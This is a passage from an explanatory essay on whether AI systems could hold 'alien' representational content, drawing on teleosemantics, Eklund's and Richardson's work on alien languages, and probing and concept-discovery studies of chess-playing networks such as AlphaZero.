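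Another test is model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, usually through a simple trained conversion. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that such conversions preserved planning performance in several pairs of models that predict how a scene will change. This is better evidence than a similarity score because the second model has to use the first one's states.

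But stitching would not distinguish the juice network from the gift-box network. Their weights are identical, so each would work exactly as well with the other's early layers as with its own. Training both networks further on the new apples would reveal the difference. Labels from the sugar meter would train the juice network to stop rejecting these apples, while labels from the colour chart would leave the gift-box network unchanged.

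## Whether a machine could represent what humans cannot express

"Sweet" and "green" are ordinary words, so people can say what each apple network represents once they know how its company trained it. Cappelen and Dever argue that a machine might also have alien content, which human languages have no words for and perhaps never could.

### An unnamed cause and an unreadable map

Their first example is the system that investigates why lifespans in a community are falling. Suppose it reports a single factor and gives some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances. Epidemiologists might not see what these have in common, but they would still know that the system was sorting things into those that have the factor and those that lack it, as the word "contagious" does. With enough instances, people might learn to sort new cases in the same way.

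The second example is a system that makes maps and can change its own methods to represent an area better. At first, anyone can recognise the roads and coastlines. Then the system adopts a projection that people find unnatural and stops using ordinary geometry. It merges distances in space, distances in time and political relations, and the meaning of each symbol comes to depend on all the others. Eventually nobody can translate the maps into anything they would recognise as a map, or tell whether a given mark works like a name, a description or something else.

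A sceptic could say that the system has stopped making maps. On a teleosemantic theory, that depends on whether anything still uses its output. If delivery robots follow the maps and arrive on time because of a systematic correspondence between the maps and the area, the maps have content, however odd they look. If nothing has ever used the later maps successfully, there is no past success to give them content.

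Cappelen and Dever distinguish alien content from an alien way of acquiring content, and hold that a system could have either without the other. Their example of an alien way of acquiring content is GPT-3, an early language model that learned partly from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. What GPT-3 means by "snow is white" may depend on how the archive's software extracts and stores text. No person's words get their meaning that way, but GPT-3 could still mean what people mean, that snow is white. Conversely, a machine could learn from rewards, as a rat does, and acquire a category that no human has. Teleosemantics can therefore allow for alien content without a special theory for machines.

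### Eklund's three grades

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems really use language, and sorts such examples into three grades.

The mildest grade, which includes the lifespan factor, consists of odd predicates such as Goodman's green-then-blue "grue". Eklund thinks a language could easily contain such words, including some that people could never learn in practice. He sets them aside because "grue" plays the same grammatical role as "green", and he wants to know whether a language could differ from ours in structure, not just in which properties it has words for. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, he cites a language from a Borges story, in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Even this language, which relies on verbs, stays within familiar grammatical categories.

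In the second grade, sentences are true or false but consist of unfamiliar parts. The philosopher Agustín Rayo describes a language whose symbols are all of one type. No symbol names or describes an object, but together the symbols pick out a set of ways the world could be, much as coordinates pick out a point.

Representations in the third grade have no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that GPT-3's English sentences might really express constraints on probabilities. Eklund points out that this lack of truth conditions need not be very strange, since some philosophers already think moral statements express attitudes and describe nothing. A stranger case would be a sentence that describes the world, as "snow is white" does, but is correct or incorrect by some standard other than truth.

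It is hard to tell whether a language really belongs to the second or third grade. "Socrates Plato" is not an English sentence, but a community could adopt the convention that two names side by side mean that their bearers are the same person, so the sentence would look alien but have an ordinary meaning. A language could also look ordinary but have an alien structure. On one view of linguistics, associated with Noam Chomsky, humans learn language using innate structures specific to it, while neural networks use general learning methods. Eklund considers whether a network's English sentences might therefore have a different underlying structure from ours. He sees serious problems with this, because a general learner could still learn the structure of English. He takes more seriously the possibility that a language a machine developed for itself would be structured differently.

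Eklund believes alien languages are possible mainly because he has found no good argument against them. That is a reasonable basis for believing they are possible, but it gives little reason to think any existing machine has such a language.

Teleosemantics makes some of these grades easier to accept than others. A bee's dance represents a place without anything quite like a name or a predicate, so content does not require the structure of a human sentence. The third grade is harder to accept, because teleosemantic theories identify content with a condition that explains success, and such a condition normally either holds or does not. Probabilities may be an exception. One day's weather does not make a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain true or false, but a long series of forecasts can be more or less accurate. Training could keep a state because that state made a system's forecasts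 more accurate.

### Naming whatever the machine represents

Richardson (2026) argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* that human languages can represent anything that any language can. Suppose that angels use the word "flurg" for something that no human word describes. An English speaker can say, "Let F refer to whatever the angels refer to with 'flurg'," and F is then an English word for that thing. In the same way, people can call whoever robbed the grocery store "Pete the Robber" without knowing who he is.

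Eklund anticipated this move, which he calls piggybacking, in *Alien Structure* (2024). He replies that F refers to the right thing but does not present it as the angels' word does. Similarly, someone could let the letter "A" mean that Socrates is wise, but "A" seems to lack the separate parts that "Socrates is wise" has for the man and his wisdom.

Richardson answers that people can stipulate structure too. They could decide that the crossbar of the "A" stands for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise. They could also decide that F has whatever logical form "flurg" has, or at least preserves the features that matter. He accepts that such stipulations might never work in practice, but sees nothing that makes them impossible in principle.

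The comparison with "A" is less helpful than it seems. People can give that letter a structure because they already understand "Socrates is wise". Someone who stipulates that F has the form of "flurg" does not know what that form is, so she cannot tell what follows from a sentence containing F.

Richardson accepts that something like this is missing, and his account of alien language explains it by distinguishing two ways of understanding a sentence. A person understands a sentence indirectly if she knows that it has a certain meaning, and directly if hearing it leads her to have the thought it expresses. The English speaker knows that "flurg" refers to whatever the angels use it for, but may be unable to think what an angel thinks on hearing it. For Richardson, a language is alien if understanding all of it directly requires mental abilities that understanding human languages does not, or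 requires familiar abilities to work in a fundamentally different way. His example is a language that can be understood only by forming mental images. Oddly, this means humans might directly understand an alien language, because they can form images even if English does not require them to.

Richardson's argument also concerns only language. He allows that there may be facts humans cannot represent in thought, because thoughts, unlike public words, perhaps cannot borrow their reference from other speakers. Millikan would be more optimistic about thought. On her theory, a person can form a unicept of African dormice just by hearing about them, so someone who heard enough true sentences about flurg could collect information about it. That person might learn that flurg is rare in winter and harmful to birds, and still be unable to recognise it without an angel's help.

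### Bridging and integration

According to Donald Davidson, an interpreter can always translate a speaker by working out what the speaker believes and wants. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why this might fail with a machine. The interpreter might see that the machine is classifying things but find no human category that groups them the same way. The machine might also have no beliefs or desires. They suggest two ways of communicating without translation, which they call bridging and integration.

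In bridging, people keep their own contents and link them to the machine's. Doctors might rely on similarity and treat the lifespan factor as roughly like an infection. They might also understand only part of an output, just as a verbal description captures only part of what a painting shows. If there is neither similarity nor overlap, people need a new way of matching the two. Cappelen and Dever model this on the word "ouch", which on some views expresses pain without stating anything. "I am in pain" does state something, so its content is different, but a listener who treats "ouch" as if it meant "I am in pain" will usually respond sensibly. To match a machine's output in this way, people would have to know what role the output plays.

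In integration, people acquire the machine's content themselves. They might introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever feature the machine detects when its red light flashes. If the word means "has the feature that makes the red light flash", it is easy to introduce, but people learn very little from it. Similarly, anybody can define "iliadic" to mean whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, without learning any Greek. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, with the machine only helping to determine which feature that is. If an engineer rewired the light to flash for something else, "gloobish" would apply to different things on the first definition but to the same things on the second.

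They are unsure whether people can defer to a machine in this second way, because deferring to someone may involve respecting what that person knows. Teleosemantics can avoid this difficulty. If doctors isolate gloobish patients and more people survive because those patients have the feature, the doctors' use of the word acquires its own history of success. The word can then be about the feature even if nobody respects the machine.

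### How training could produce alien content

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the states of machines may have partly or wholly alien contents because machines have alien training histories and success conditions. Human categories reflect human needs, such as finding food and recognising faces, so a machine that succeeds at a very different task could represent very different things.

A system with an unusual task may still represent something ordinary. The lifespan system would represent its strange factor only if that factor explained why its predictions had been right, rather than merely fitting them as the quoverfly rule fits past chases. If an ordinary parasite explained their success better, the state would represent the parasite.

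Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model could have alien content even if it learned only from human text. People write mostly about things they have words for, but their writing also contains patterns they are unaware of. Suppose that people who are tired, typing on a phone and writing in their second language tend to choose slightly different words, and that nobody has noticed this. A model that detects this combination will predict the next word better, so training will preserve the state that detects it. That state would then represent a kind of writer that no human has identified.

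That kind of writer is easy to describe in English, but a real example might combine hundreds of differently weighted conditions. Human text also favours familiar categories, because writers' own categories strongly affect which word comes next. A model trained to predict text may therefore have a mix of human and alien contents.

Teleosemantics allows for content that no human could express, because a correspondence between a machine's internal state and the world can explain the machine's success even if nobody can state it. Such content is hard to identify, however, because researchers establish what a state represents by explaining how it contributed to success, and giving that explanation means describing the content. If they cannot explain it, they may be unable to tell whether the content is inexpressible or they have failed to find ordinary content.

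### Looking for human concepts in a chess network

Chess is a convenient place to look for alien content because players have developed a large vocabulary for the game over centuries, and machines now play it better than any human. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster strength without searching ahead. They looked for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight in enemy territory).

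Their standard positions came from a collection of 1,500 that experts had labelled by concept. They trained three kinds of probe to tell from the network's activations whether a position illustrated a given concept, and compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of its 18 layers. Guessing would be right about half the time. The best probes were up to about 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 accuracy had usually fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become more alien in the deeper layers.

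Lomasov and colleagues also tested 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. The probes did worse on these than on standard positions. The best kind of probe fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts and from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent for control of the centre. The paper describes the general drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but the falls in its results range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. This fits its much weaker play at Chess960, but the drop may be partly due to the probes having been trained only on standard positions.

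The lower scores in the deeper layers have at least three possible explanations: the probes may have failed, the network may encode the same concepts in a different format, or its deeper states may have different contents.

The study's own results give reason to doubt the probes. Two of the three kinds read the activations only at the token the network uses to estimate how likely it is to play a move. The third kind read all 79 tokens. It could have matched one of the simpler kinds by giving no weight to the other 78, but on standard chess it scored only 57 to 67 per cent, while that simpler kind scored 71 to 82. It therefore missed information available in the activations. Lomasov and colleagues also report no results for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 85 per cent is due to training.

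McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) made those comparisons in an earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. The program they examined learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. They trained most of their probes on about 100,000 positions and compared the results with probes of the raw board and of an untrained network. Many human concepts were much easier to read from the trained network. Probe accuracy typically rose through the early layers and then stayed level, although for some concepts it fell. Human concepts therefore do not necessarily fade in the deeper layers of a strong chess program.

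McGrath and colleagues also compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. Many human concepts became easier to find as the program improved, though a few, such as one measure of threats, later became harder to find. Comparing versions is a better test of whether stronger play leads to stranger representations than comparing layers of one network, because the layers are steps in the same calculation rather than players of different strength.

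Another possibility is that Lomasov and colleagues' network kept information about outposts but changed its format, so their probes could not easily read it. Researchers had similar trouble reading the board in the Othello model until they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

If the content does change, it need not become alien. The last layers have to evaluate a move. Once earlier layers have taken the outpost into account in evaluating a knight move, the later ones may need to represent only that the move is good, which any player can express. To show that the content was alien, researchers would have to find out what the deeper states represent, for example by altering them and observing how the network's moves change.

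McGrath and colleagues offer a clearer example of different content. They used AlphaZero's activations to predict how Stockfish, a conventional chess program, would score a position. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for captures still to come. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its scoring formula does not need to. On a theory like Millikan's, the two scores have different contents because different kinds of search use them, but both contents are easy to state in English. Stockfish's score represents roughly how good the position is as it stands, and AlphaZero's represents roughly how good it will be after the exchange.

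### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did not start from human concepts. They searched AlphaZero's activations for new ones in three stages:

1. **Finding candidates.** They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers, v, with as few large entries as possible, such that v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the worse line) at each step.
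2. **Checking that another program could learn them.** They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a candidate, and tested it on new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. **Checking that they were new.** They kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

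Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
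| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues found that training the weaker program on the illustrative positions helped it more than training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

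A failed probe is a less likely explanation here than in the other chess study, because the weaker program improved on positions it had not seen. It is harder to say whether the concepts have new content, because the novelty test compares patterns of activation, which are the vehicles of representation, not its content. A pattern could be rare in human games without representing anything that humans cannot express.

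The published examples seem to be new combinations of familiar ideas. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. White could later give up the queen for a long-term advantage that depended on this weakness. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but would not normally combine them this way. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as "superhuman knowledge", so their claim does not require AlphaZero to represent anything alien to humans.

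They admit that it is hard to say exactly what this puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept. The concept may therefore be a category without a name, like the lifespan factor. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before and two of four afterwards. If he learned the concept and wasn't just looking for unusual moves, he acquired a machine's category from examples, much as Cappelen and Dever imagine people doing with the lifespan factor.

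The study was unlikely to find a concept that nobody could learn, because it discarded candidates that another program could not learn from examples. AlphaZero also learned to win under the same rules as human players, so its success conditions were almost the same as theirs. A system that sorts hospital records or redraws its own maps could have much less familiar success conditions, and would be a better place to look for alien content.
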